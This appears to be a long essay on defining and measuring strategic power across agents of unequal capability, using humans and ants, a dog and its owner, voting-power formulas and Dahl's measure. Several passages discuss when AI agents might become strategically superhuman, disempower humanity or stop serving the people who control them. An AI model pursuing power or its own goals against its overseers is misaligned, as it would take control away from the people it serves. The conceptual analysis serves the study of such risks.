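# Defining and measuring strategic power between agents of very different capability

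## What strategic power is, and what a comparison must specify

Strategic power is an agent's ability, in its actual situation, to bring about a wide range of outcomes it might want, including against opposition. An agent is anything whose behaviour people can usefully explain as the pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, a state, an AI system or, as a limiting case, an insect colony. Political theorists have argued over the concept of power for decades, but nearly always as a relation between human beings. More recently, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have used it to ask whether AI systems might come to hold more power than people do. The concept is hard to apply to such cases because the parties may differ enormously in what they can do and what they want, and nobody has settled what would make a comparison between them true.

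Humans and ants are a useful first comparison because hardly anyone doubts that humans are more powerful. Yet ants are doing well. The University of Sydney's *Ant-Man is only tapping into a portion of the real superpowers* (2023) estimates that more than 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any one time, or about two and a half million for every person. Argentine ants build supercolonies of billions of workers that cover 6,000 square kilometres, and a swarm of army ants can kill a lizard or a frog. Most ants forage, fight and raise their young much as they would if there were no people. But the biologist Jack Longino warned in a report by DW that species adapted to cool, high ground will have nowhere higher to move as the climate warms.

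Ants do not obey people and have not disappeared, so human superiority cannot consist in their obedience or disappearance. An account of power should explain why the confident judgment that humans are more powerful than ants is right, if it is, before anyone relies on that account in a disputed case.

### Ability, resources and use

People use "power" loosely for several things that don't always occur together in practice. Capability is an agent's skill at tasks, regardless of its resources or position. Resources are what an agent can draw on, such as money, territory, numbers, energy or computing power. Power is what an agent can bring about with its capability and resources in its situation, and an agent exercises power when it uses them to bring something about on a particular occasion.

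Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) did much to distinguish these. It argues that power is an ability, and that it is a mistake to identify power with either its use or the things that make it possible. Philosophers often illustrate the point with whisky, which has the power to make a drinker drunk even while it sits in an unopened bottle. The alcohol, which explains the power, is its vehicle, and the drunkenness is its exercise.

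Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, cites Morriss for the "exercise fallacy", the error of seeing power only where somebody visibly exerts it. People could destroy most of the ant nests they walk past, and a count of destroyed nests would miss nearly all of that power. Morriss's "vehicle fallacy" is the error of reducing power to resources. Twenty quadrillion ants are a vast resource, but we can't infer from their number what they can do.

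Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, rejects half of this, arguing that reducing power to resources is no fallacy so long as one measures the resources relationally. What a sum of money can do, for example, depends on how much money everyone else has. This is a good objection, and it explains why lists of assets are of some use to analysts. But measuring a resource relative to everyone else's holdings already requires thinking about what the others could do with theirs. Dowding accepts this and concludes that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power. The method is harder to apply between species, because there is no obvious rate of exchange between a billion workers and a bulldozer.

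Morriss also distinguishes ability from ableness. A poor man with sound teeth has the ability to eat caviar, because he could eat it if somebody served it to him. He lacks the ableness, because he cannot afford any. Strategic power is a kind of ableness, which is why its definition includes the words "in its actual situation".

The situation includes other agents, and what they want can change. Dowding handles this with a thought experiment, which *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) describes in order to criticise the theory around it. The experiment holds the whole world fixed except for what everybody else wants, and varies those wants in every possible way. An agent's power is the probability, over all those variations, that it gets what it wants if it acts. Neighbours turning hostile therefore changes the agent's luck but not its power. Similarly, if an ant colony in a nature reserve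 thrives because people who like ants protect it, their liking adds nothing to the colony's power on this account.

Capability also differs from power, and writers on AI have been slower to notice this. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and being told that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person alive. Patel accepted that this was a definition of power, which in human societies comes largely from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. A reader of Patel's essay replied that an AI system might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands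 of copies that work together. That may be so, but such a system's power would depend partly on social skill and numbers, which implies that scientific brilliance alone would not be enough.

Extra capability can reduce an agent's power if others have to trust the agent. A post from AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a client who might prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI system, because only the human is sure to be incapable of hacking the accounts. The post adds that a creature alone in the universe would never face this problem. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* uses a related distinction between inherent power, which is part of the agent itself, and granted power, which other people lend it and can presumably take back.

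Some authors define capability in terms of power. In a report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith counts a system as having "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer significant power in today's world. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* lists these tasks as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The reference to today's world matters because the skills that confer power depend on how a society works.

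### Power-to and power-over

One tradition defines power as power-to, the ability to bring outcomes about. Thomas Hobbes described a person's power this way, as their present means to obtain some future good, and the French word for power, *pouvoir*, also means "to be able". Another tradition defines power as power-over, the ability to get another agent to do what it otherwise would not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) takes its classic statement of power-over from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Robert Dahl's 1957 measure, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can change what B does, is also a measure of power-over.

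Weber's definition of power is broader than Dahl's, so it better fits cases like humans and ants. A driver who bulldozes a nest has power over the ants in Weber's sense, because the driver carries out a plan despite their resistance, even though the driver doesn't get them to do anything, as Dahl's definition would require.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the sociologist Steven Lukes treated power as power-over, which A exercises over B when A affects B against B's interests. The book describes three dimensions of this power. The powerful may prevail in open conflict, control the agenda so that a grievance never comes up for decision, or shape what other people believe and want so that no grievance forms. Parts of this carry over to other species by analogy. A planning committee approves a road without hearing any case for the colonies in its path, and people have bred dogs to want human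 company. By 2005 Lukes had changed position. Like Morriss, he now treated power as a potential that its holder may never use, and power-over as one variety of power-to.

Not everyone accepts that ordering. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that power-to and power-over are different concepts. Pansardi (2011) argues in *'Power to' and 'Power over'* that power-to refers to social relations just as power-over does, and that both are aspects of a single concept of social power. Morriss replies in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that human interdependence is a fact about the world and does not change the concept of ability, and calls for a narrower account of power-over. Morriss has the better argument for comparisons across species, because humans and ants have almost no social relations with each other, and it still makes sense to ask what each can do.

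A deeper objection is that all these definitions are circular. Parietti points out that "can" means "has the power to", so "A has power if A can get B to act" explains power in terms of power. This seems correct about definitions, but it is a limited problem for comparisons. Comparing agents requires a way to detect more and less power, and Parietti allows that conditions for detecting power may fall short of defining it.

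The purpose of the concept also matters. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012) starts from Morriss's three reasons why people need concepts of power. In practical contexts, people want to know what they and others can do, as when the CIA, in Brian Barry's example, needs to know whom to bribe. In moral contexts, people want to know whom to hold responsible. In evaluative contexts, they judge a society by how far its citizens can meet their own needs and stay free of other people's power.

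In a 2025 preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes attributes social power only to agents who can answer for what they do, and not to machines or algorithms. Lukes relies on an argument by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others that large AI models are a cultural technology, like printing and internet search, and adds that neither machines nor animals can stand back and judge what is moral. This restriction is reasonable if the purpose is to assign blame, since it would be odd to blame an ant colony for the damage it does. But someone who has to deal with an ant colony or an AI system needs to know what it can bring about, and can find that out without first deciding whether it makes sense to blame it.

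### Whose power, and with what tools

Anyone who says that humans are more powerful than ants has to specify which humans and which ants. One person is clearly more powerful than one ant. Comparing all people with all ants is harder to make sense of, because neither collection acts as an agent. Ant colonies fight each other over nest sites, territory and food, and Scientific American's *Battles among Ants Resemble Human Warfare* notes that some species kidnap their competitors and enslave them. Within a colony, however, ants usually cooperate. Ask Biologist's *Secrets of a Superorganism* describes most colonies as united in the pursuit of survival, growth and reproduction. They do this without a leader, since queens lay eggs but give no orders. Scientific American reports that workers who individually know little make fighting decisions that turn out well for the group. The colony is therefore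 the natural unit for ants, while the human unit could be a household, a firm, an army or a state.

A claim about whole kinds of agent is best read as a claim about the groups that members of each kind can form. Adding up individuals is a mistake, because a thousand people working at cross purposes may achieve less than fifty working together. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* attributes human power over other animals to coordination as well as cleverness. Patel's contrast between the pauper Trevithick and imperial Britain also depends on coordination.

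Tools and resources come next. Ben Weinstein-Raun (2025), in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, offers a definition that takes them seriously. Weinstein-Raun wanted to say when humanity should count as having lost out to AI agents, and found the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, too indifferent to which capabilities matter. The proposed replacement is the "strategically superhuman" agent, one that is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. At present, Weinstein-Raun suggests, such action takes at least three sorts of skill:

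- modelling and predicting the world, above all people and groups of people;
- persuading, manipulating, delegating and building coalitions;
- planning and gathering resources over years, and changing the plan as events require.

Among humans these are the skills of the ablest chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

The important word in the definition is "action". One commenter described a small agent on a laptop, with little money, that reasons well but gets little done, and argued that its existence would not mean humanity had lost. Weinstein-Raun agreed. Such an agent would qualify only if it had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. An AI system inside a perfectly sealed simulation has no strategic power, however well it plans, because nothing it does can affect the world outside.

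This is the right way to think about strategic power, but the definition combines skill and resources, so a finding that an AI agent is not strategically superhuman leaves open whether it lacks ability or only money. The difference matters a great deal to anyone about to give it money. Gathering resources is also one of the listed skills, so an agent that has little today may soon acquire more. A careful comparison would state what each side has now and, separately, what it could acquire in the time allowed.

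Another commenter raised a more awkward objection, which is that people use AI systems too. If the definition compares agents with the best human groups using AI, the threshold for "superhuman" rises as AI makes those groups stronger, and AI agents might never cross it, however powerful AI becomes. If the definition instead refers to humans without AI, an agent could cross the threshold and still be weaker than the AI-assisted people around it, so crossing it would not mean that humanity had lost.

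Weinstein-Raun was content to let the threshold move, since human strategic capacity has always changed. The invention of crowdfunding, for example, let people coordinate in ways they previously could not. Weinstein-Raun thought such improvements could in principle keep humans ahead, but did not see them as the main hope, because an AI agent could copy many of them. Brain-computer interfaces and genetic enhancement of children would be exceptions, because an AI system cannot simply adopt changes to human bodies and brains.

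*Cyborg periods* describes two transitions that may occur in any given domain, first from humans working alone to humans working with AI, and later from these mixed teams to AI alone. Each transition gives a different threshold for calling AI "more powerful than humans". Comparing AI with unaided people shows how far its ability has come, but comparing it with people who have the best AI tools they control is much more informative about who would get their way in a dispute. Anyone who uses the phrase should therefore give the date and say what equipment the humans have.

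The word "control" matters here. An AI system or an ally counts among a state's resources only while it does what the state wants. If it starts to pursue its own goals, it no longer counts toward the state's power and must be treated as a separate agent in the comparison.

### Which sense of power

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, uses three people to distinguish three kinds of power. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance, a place at the top of a ranking in which everyone else backs down. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he sent them home with gifts that were often worth more, so his dominance did not get him good terms of trade. Kevin Systrom had a great deal of bargaining power, the ability to get things from others in exchange. Hardly anybody had to obey him, but Facebook paid a billion dollars in 2012 for Instagram, the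 13-employee company he had co-founded. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, had the third kind, the ability to get what he wanted. In 1774, when smallpox was spreading, he deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, which he knew protected milkmaids from smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year. The king's authority and money could not get him that protection, because hardly anyone knew how to provide it and few people could tell real remedies from false ones.

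These notions differ in how they can be measured. Dominance gives a ranking. If Bob backs down to Alice, and Carol backs down to Bob, then Carol will usually back down to Alice. Bargaining power roughly reduces to a single budget, because nearly everything in a large market has a price. The ability to get what one wants does not reduce to one number in the same way, because knowing how to prevent smallpox does not help with proving a theorem. If that is right, there may be no single answer to which of two agents is more powerful when they are good at different things.

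Wentworth expected highly capable agents, including future AI systems, to have little use for dominance, because it looks like a crude way that animals evolved to avoid harmful fights. A reader replied that this was backwards. The reader argued that dominance underlies defence, law, taxes and public spending, and will continue to do so however clever agents become, while abundant intelligence would make insights like Jesty's less scarce. The reply is persuasive about states. Systrom's share of the sale price was worth having because a government that could overcome any rival on its territory would enforce the contract. That kind of bargaining power depends on someone's dominance, even if the person who has the bargaining power never gives an order.

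Ranking and trade are of little use for comparing the power of humans and ants, because no ant recognises a human as its superior and the two have nothing to negotiate. A wider sense of dominance does apply, in which one agent dominates another if it reliably wins the conflicts it chooses to contest, whether or not the loser submits. Power can also mean the ability to get what one wants.

Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* asks whether AI systems that gained power would thereby disempower people, and distinguishes three meanings of "disempower". Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power-over. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent and the coach acts for their good. On some accounts, including Philip Pettit's, domination exists even if the powerful party never uses its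 power. Incapacitation is the loss of power-to, especially the capacity to build a decent life by finding food and shelter, forming relationships and doing meaningful things. Disenfranchisement is humanity's collective loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Someone can suffer one of these without the others. A well-fed population with no say in its future has been disenfranchised but keeps most of its everyday capacities. One agent can also gain power-to without another losing any. Bales gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich while leaving other people healthier and more capable. Illegitimate power-over always involves a loss for someone else, because whenever one party dominates, another is dominated. For ants, incapacitation is the one that plainly applies, as when a car park is built over a colony. Legitimacy hardly applies to ants, and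 they had no influence over civilisation to lose.

### Which goals, and over what period

Pablo Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* says that an agent has power with respect to an outcome to the extent that it can voluntarily determine whether that outcome occurs. On this definition, an agent can be called powerful in general only after someone specifies which outcomes count.

The choice of outcomes can decide the result of a comparison. Ants would do well on a list of only what ants pursue, such as food within reach of the nest and a new generation of queens, and bacteria would do well on a list drawn up for bacteria. "General-purpose" power means power over a wide range of outcomes, including many that the agent does not currently want. People could divert a river or fill a valley with ants if they wanted to, but no ant colony could divert a river, whatever it wanted. The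 definition that Bales takes from Carlsmith includes this breadth, since it counts as power whatever helps many kinds of agent towards many kinds of objective. Money and control of energy or computing technology both meet that definition.

General-purpose power does not require an agent to be better at every task. The agent only has to be able to get the outcome by some route. Weinstein-Raun notes that an AI system does not need to be good at physically turning a Rubik's cube, because it can pay or persuade a person to do it. This partly answers the worry that abilities like Jesty's do not add up, because an agent that can hire, trade or learn can convert one ability into another, though imperfectly, as Louis XV found.

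A comparison must also specify how much each possible goal counts. These weights form a goal distribution, which is the set of assumed probabilities of the goals an agent might have. A distribution weighted heavily toward goals about underground tunnels would make ants look powerful. Almost any broad distribution seems likely to give the same result for humans and ants, but the weights could matter a great deal when comparing a large state with a capable AI system.

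Gilabert's word "voluntarily" excludes unintended effects, which people readily mistake for power. For example, human industry is warming the mountains where some ants live, and those ants may die out. Hayward and Lukes record Lukes's view that agents can have power whose effects they do not intend, which is sensible for assigning responsibility. But the warming is weak evidence of strategic power. It proves that people affect ants on a large scale, but not that they can choose the effect, and the same people have found it hard to stop the warming when they tried.

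Finally, a comparison must specify a time period. A barefoot man standing among army ants has few good options in the next five minutes, and his state has none, but over a year the state could do a great deal. Weinstein-Raun's list of strategic skills includes planning on a scale of years, which suits firms and governments. A longer period favours whichever side is better at accumulating resources, and makes its present holdings less important. Over many centuries the comparison becomes less meaningful, because it is unclear whether the agents at the end are the same ones as at the start.

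### The human-ant comparison, specified

A comparison of humans and ants might be specified as follows. On one side are humans in the groups they form in 2026, from households to states, with the tools, money and institutions they have or could acquire within ten years, including any AI systems that do what they want. On the other are ant colonies of every species, up to the largest supercolonies, with their workers, their nests and any captives they take from rival colonies, but without human protectors. The comparison concerns power-to, including the power to bring about an outcome while the other side resists, and leaves out obedience, rank, trade and legitimacy. The goals cover a broad range of changes to places, materials and living things, including the other party, and goals that humans or ants already have get no extra weight. The ten-year period gives a government time to plan and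 build, and gives ants time to found new colonies. The claim to examine is that for most of these outcomes, some human group could bring the outcome about, or prevent it, whatever the ants did, and that no colony could do the same against determined people.

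## Testing whether the weaker party gets what it wants

The satisfaction test compares an agent that seems stronger, A, with one that seems weaker, B, by checking whether B gets what it wants. It counts A as more powerful if B's wants go unmet whenever A prefers a different outcome or, in a looser version, if B's wants go unmet in general. The test is attractive because wants and outcomes are usually easier to observe than abilities, and because B being miserable while A is content is some evidence that A is in charge.

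The looser version can rate a weak agent as powerful and a powerful agent as weak. A pampered dog gets nearly everything it wants, but it is plainly weaker than its owner. A ruler who wants a whole continent and holds two-thirds of it is less satisfied than a villager who wanted only a good harvest and got one, but the ruler is plainly stronger. The ruler's goals are far more demanding, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of their relative power. Most ants are also doing well, so the looser version would wrongly imply that humans are not more powerful than ants.

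The stricter version includes only cases in which A and B want different outcomes. It can't be applied to a dog whose owner never refuses it anything, because there are no such cases. It also gives the wrong result when something other than A keeps B from getting what it wants. In a desert town, a farmer wants rain and a hotel-keeper wants sun. The farmer goes without rain whenever the hotel-keeper wants sun, but the hotel-keeper has no power over the weather.

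### Success, luck and decisiveness

The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished success, luck and decisiveness in a 1980 article, "Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?" Success is getting the outcome you want, whatever caused it. Luck, as Lukes and Haglund quote Barry's definitions, is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. The dog and the hotel-keeper are mostly lucky. The ruler has less success than the villager but far more decisiveness, since much of what happens in the empire happens because the ruler wants it.

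For Barry, an actor is more powerful the wider the range of other people's opposing preferences against which it is still decisive, so being decisive on one occasion does not by itself make it powerful. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico may get its way more often. On this account, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful, and its luck could end if American interests changed.

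The dog's luck is reliable, because its owner keeps it in order to look after it. Keith Dowding calls this "systematic luck". His example is capitalists, who often get what they want from governments without doing anything, because elected politicians need a healthy economy. Lukes and Haglund object that a lasting match between a group's interests and the outcomes can't be mere chance. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians simply by carrying on their business, because investment affects who wins elections. This is a good argument about capitalists, since politicians would presumably behave differently if investors wanted something different. But it doesn't extend to everyone who reliably benefits from an arrangement. The dog's comfort is just as systematic, yet most of it would stay the same if the dog's tastes changed.

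Voting theory makes these ideas exact. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) defines a voter's success as the probability of getting the result they voted for, and their decisiveness as the probability that they get it and their vote is crucial. Luck is the probability that they get it without their vote being crucial, so success equals decisiveness plus luck, whatever the voting rule and however people vote. The paper suggests that "irrelevance" might be a better word than "luck", which would avoid some of the disagreement with Dowding.

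A simple formula connects success and decisiveness if every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Write *d* for a voter's decisiveness. With probability *d*, the other votes leave the result in this voter's hands, and the voter gets what they voted for. With probability 1 − *d*, the others have already settled the result, and the voter's own vote matches it half the time. Therefore:

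success = *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 1/2 + *d*/2

When three people decide by majority, each is decisive if the other two split. This happens half the time, so each person's decisiveness is 1/2, while their success, or how often the result matches their vote, is 3/4. The 1/4 difference is luck. If a fourth person fills in a ballot that nobody counts, their decisiveness is 0, but the result still matches their ballot half the time, so a test based on satisfaction would give them a score of 1/2 even though they have no influence.

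*Success versus decisiveness* proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. If the three majority voters always agree, for example, each has a success of 1 and a decisiveness of 0, while the formula would put their success at 1/2. Real people's wants often coincide or clash for some reason, so an observer cannot work out B's decisiveness from how often B is satisfied. Theorists once thought, because of the formula, that success and decisiveness were hardly worth separating. Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley wrote in 1979 that a well-known measure of success was a well-known measure of decisiveness "in disguise".

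How often B gets what it wants also depends on whether it wants change. If a proposal needs all three votes to pass, a voter who votes no always gets the result they voted for, while one who votes yes gets it only a quarter of the time. Yet the chance of being decisive is 1/4 in both cases. An agent that likes things as they are will look successful under rules that make change difficult, as presumably will an ant colony that only wants to keep foraging.

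*Success versus decisiveness* nevertheless defends success as a standard for choosing between voting rules. A member state in the European Union's Council of Ministers has reason to care how likely the others are to impose a proposal it opposes, whether or not its own vote would be decisive. The paper compares three rules proposed for the Council and finds that success and decisiveness can support different conclusions. This is a reason to measure success when asking how well a rule serves someone, but it doesn't make success a measure of their power.

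### Whether preferences belong in a measure of power

The voting formula treats votes as coin tosses and ignores voters' reasons. Braham and Holler (2005) argue in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that a measure of power has to ignore them. They define power as a generic ability to affect outcomes, and hold that it depends entirely on the game form, which specifies who can do what, in what order, and with what results. A game consists of a game form plus the players' preferences over the results. On this view, a player's preferences have no bearing on its power.

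Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that what a player can bring about depends on what the other players will do, which depends on what they want and on what they think the player wants. They note that one standard index of voting power is formally identical to a measure engineers use for the importance of a machine part. Governments, unlike machine parts, anticipate each other's behaviour. In their example, what Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya, could buy with his oil money depended heavily on why other governments believed he wanted imported chemicals and engineering parts. When he changed his mind and the United States responded, the outcomes open to him changed too.

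Napel and Widgrén also doubt that there is a clear line between what a person cannot do and what a person will not do. Braham and Holler would remove "arrive by lift" from the options of someone with a phobia of lifts, but not from those of someone who strongly prefers to take the stairs for exercise. Napel and Widgrén answer that aversion turns into phobia by degrees. They quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as from one in chains.

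The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Napel and Widgrén accept that power concerns the possible outcomes, not how much anyone enjoys them. They distinguish their approach from an earlier index that treats a player's average utility as its strategic power. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) defend that index in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*. Averaging over many possible preferences reduces the effect of one lucky match between what a player wants and the outcome. But the person with the uncounted ballot would still score 1/2, so this average has to be compared with what someone without any influence would get.

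Napel and Widgrén are right that a comparison of A and B has to include A's wants, because those wants determine how A will respond. Braham and Holler are also right that B's score should not depend on what B happens to want. A test can meet both requirements by holding A's wants fixed and varying B's.

### Wants that have adapted

Another reason to vary B's wants is that B may have learned to want only what it can have. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines adaptive preferences as those people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or possible. The social theorist Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought this happened unconsciously,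 as a reaction to the discomfort of having a desire one cannot fulfil. The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned that people who have been poor for a long time may stop hoping for things they have no chance of getting, so their reported satisfaction can hide how badly off they are.

The satisfaction test gives a perverse result in these cases, because A can raise B's score by making B give up on what it wants. A tenant who has given up on repairs has fewer unmet wants than one who still complains, but no more power over the landlord. Breakey notes that few commentators would dismiss adapted preferences entirely, and the tenant may well be happier for having given up. But someone comparing the tenant's power with the landlord's needs to know what would happen if the tenant did want the roof mended.

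*Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001) makes a similar argument about freedom, distinguishing a satisfied preference from a decisive one. If B's preference is decisive, B gets an outcome because B prefers it, and would have got the alternative by preferring that. Without the second condition, a prisoner could become free just by coming to like prison. B's preference can be decisive even if B makes no choice at the time. In an example of Sen's, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know the patient would refuse it, even though they think it would help.

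Pettit's lecture *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (2009) expresses the point in probabilities. Thomas Hobbes held that a locked tennis court is no obstacle to a man who does not want to play. On that view, a person who can stay or leave is more likely to be free the lower this sum is:

P(stay) × P(interference if they stay) + P(leave) × P(interference if they leave)

Suppose a jailer stops anyone who tries to leave but lets anyone stay. A prisoner who is equally likely to try either has a 1/2 probability of being stopped. If the prisoner comes to prefer staying and is certain to stay, that probability falls to 0, and the prisoner counts as free under this measure. Isaiah Berlin argued that freedom requires a low probability of interference with each option, including the ones the person does not choose. Pettit accepts this requirement but considers it incomplete.

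### Changing the wants one at a time

These arguments suggest a repaired version of the satisfaction test, which goes as follows:

1. List the matters B might care about, including any on which B has given up hope. Note what B wants on each and what actually happens.
2. Take one matter and suppose that B wanted something else. Keep A's wants, B's other wants and everyone's resources as they are.
3. Work out what would happen, allowing A to respond to B's new want.
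4. Count the matter in B's favour only if the outcome changes to fit the new want. Then restore the original want and go on to the next matter.

B's decisiveness score is the share of matters on which the outcome follows B's wants. This test reverses Dowding's thought experiment, which holds an agent's own wants fixed and varies everyone else's. It is closer to Napel and Widgrén's *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004), which measures a player's power by how sensitive the outcome is to changes in what that player does.

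The third step holds A's wants fixed but lets A's behaviour change. If a dog starts leaving its chicken, an owner who wants it to eat will try something else. In a study of European Union lawmaking, Napel and Widgrén similarly let every other player reconsider its strategy after one player's preferences changed. They also describe an alternative in which the others carry on as planned, so the player can surprise them. A dog that steals a chicken from the kitchen counter gets some power from surprise, but probably not for long, because the owner will learn to shut the door.

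The table below applies the test to a dog and its owner. The ten wants and the results are invented to illustrate the method.

| Matter | What the dog wants now | Does it get this? | Changed want | Does the outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | Chicken | Yes | Fish | Yes |
| Sleeping place | The sofa | Yes | The hall rug | Yes |
| Evenings | Company | Yes | To be left alone | Yes |
| The postman | To bark | Yes | To stay quiet | Yes |
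| Morning walk | The park | Yes | The high street | No |
| Home | This house | Yes | The neighbour's house | No |
| Nights | To be indoors | Yes | To roam the town | No |
| Holidays | To go along | Yes | To stay behind | No |
| Other dogs | None in the house | Yes | A companion | No |
| The vet | To stay away | No | To go | No |

The dog gets what it wants on nine matters out of ten, but the outcome follows its wants on only four. Its success is therefore 0.9, its decisiveness 0.4 and its luck 0.5. If the dog came to enjoy the vet, it would get what it wants on that matter, but its decisiveness would not rise, because it would be taken to the vet either way. If the dog's wants on each matter were settled by tossing a coin, the voting formula would give an average success of 0.7. The remaining 0.2 of its actual success arises because this dog happens to like the life its owner has arranged.

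To compare the two, we also need the owner's score, which we get by holding the dog's wants fixed and changing the owner's. Suppose the outcome follows the owner's wants on everything except the barking, which the owner has tried and failed to stop. The owner then scores nine and the dog four, so the repaired test correctly ranks the owner as more powerful, which the simple test failed to do. The scores add up to more than ten because either of them could change dinner, the sleeping place and the evenings by wanting something different.

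The test also gives the expected result in the other clear cases. The empire would change if the ruler wanted something different, but would hardly change if the villager did. If an ant colony somehow came to want a river diverted, the river would still follow the same course.

The scores depend on which outcomes count and how much. In the table, the dog's choice of dinner counts as much as where it lives. Lukes and Haglund argue that an agent's overall power depends on the significance of the outcomes it can bring about, and that nobody can judge significance without making value judgments. Changing one want at a time can also overstate B's power. An owner who would grant any one new wish might refuse ten together, so it helps to change some wants together when A's patience or money is limited.

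### The kindly master

Three of the dog's four points depend on the owner's kindness. The dog can have fish for dinner because the owner wants it to be happy, and the test holds everything the owner wants fixed. If the owner were devoted enough to give the dog whatever it wanted, the dog would score nearly ten, but it would be no better able to resist a less devoted owner. The test shows that the outcome depends on what the weaker party wants, but not whether it would still do so if the stronger party stopped caring.

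Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, have thought about this problem mainly through slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard case in which a generally well-meaning master has the right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases. He may rarely interfere with them, but republicans deny that this makes them free. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) identifies freedom with not being subject to another person's will, even if that person is benevolent. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) says that the Romans saw the slave as the clearest example of an unfree person, however much latitude the master allowed.

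In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit therefore adds a second requirement. B's preference has to be decisive whatever B prefers, and it can't depend on anyone's favour to be decisive. The argument has the same form as the one about the prisoner. If a master's goodwill were enough to make a slave free, slaves could free themselves by flattery, which Pettit finds absurd. The 2009 lecture expresses the two requirements as four probabilities. For a person choosing whether to stay or leave, the chance of interference with each option has to be low whether the powerful party is friendly or hostile.

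Repeating the test with a hostile owner lowers the dog's score from four to one, because dinner, the sleeping place and the evenings no longer follow its wants. The remaining point is for barking, and the owner could stop that too by buying a muzzle. Pettit allows that independence of favour comes in degrees, according to how difficult it is for others to impose their will. The dog's position is therefore better on matters such as barking, where the owner would have to spend money or effort to get their way.

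Critics reply that this standard is too demanding. Almost anyone could seriously harm a stranger after a drastic enough change of heart, and it seems strange to say that every stranger thereby limits one's freedom. Niko Kolodny has also challenged the weight that republicans give to non-domination in deciding what the state should do. The first criticism has some force for estimates of strategic power. Napel and Widgrén would give little weight to very unlikely situations, which is reasonable for forecasting what B will be able to do next year. But A's goodwill may be hard to predict, and the definition of strategic power includes getting one's way against opposition. It therefore makes sense to report both scores, with A as it is and with A hostile, along with an estimate of how likely A is to turn hostile.

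B may also be able to produce A's goodwill. A skilled courtier might win over a king who began as an enemy, and could perhaps do the same with the next king. Pettit would say that the courtier is still unfree, which seems right, but the courtier has a strategic ability that the dog may lack. The repaired test cannot distinguish the courtier from the dog because it starts with A's goodwill already in place. A test that could do so would have to start with a hostile A, let B try to win A over, and then check whether the outcomes follow B's wants.

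Another difficulty is that A may shape what B wants, which Lukes counted as a form of power. Suppose voters can elect any candidate they like but get all their news from the governing party. Their decisiveness is high, because the result would change if their wants did. But the party wins every time, because it does much to shape what they want. Imagining B with different wants cannot detect this, because it leaves out how B came to have its wants and who could change them.

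## Testing who prevails when wants conflict

The conflict test measures the relative power of two agents, A and B, by whose wants prevail when their wants conflict. Matters on which A and B agree don't count, so a pampered dog doesn't rate as powerful just because it likes the life its owner has arranged. The test ranks humans above ants, as expected, because when people want a car park where a colony wants to stay, the people prevail.

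If we count only the conflicts that happen, though, the test can get an easy case wrong. The dog in the table above disagrees with its owner only about going to the vet, where the owner wins, and barking, where the dog wins. Each wins once, but they clearly aren't equally powerful. The owner would also win a dispute about where the dog lives, but that dispute never arises because the dog likes the house. A useful version of the test has to include conflicts that could happen, using past conflicts only as evidence of how those would go.

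### Dahl's measure

Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) contains the best-known way to put a number on prevailing. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does *x* if A takes some action, and *p*₂ the probability that B does *x* if A does not. The amount of A's power over B is then:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Suppose a regulator wants a factory to stop discharging dye into a river. The probability that the factory stops is 0.9 if the regulator threatens a fine and 0.1 if the regulator does nothing. The regulator's power over the factory in this matter is the difference, 0.8.

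The subtraction removes success that A did not cause. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have anyway, so *M* is 0. *M* is 1 when B always complies and never would have otherwise. It is negative when A's efforts make B less likely to comply, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead.

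The score also depends on the means A uses. In another of Dahl's examples, a professor politely asks a student to read a book over the holidays, and the probability that the student reads it stays at 0.01. When the professor then threatens to fail him, the probability rises to 0.99, so *M* is 0.98.

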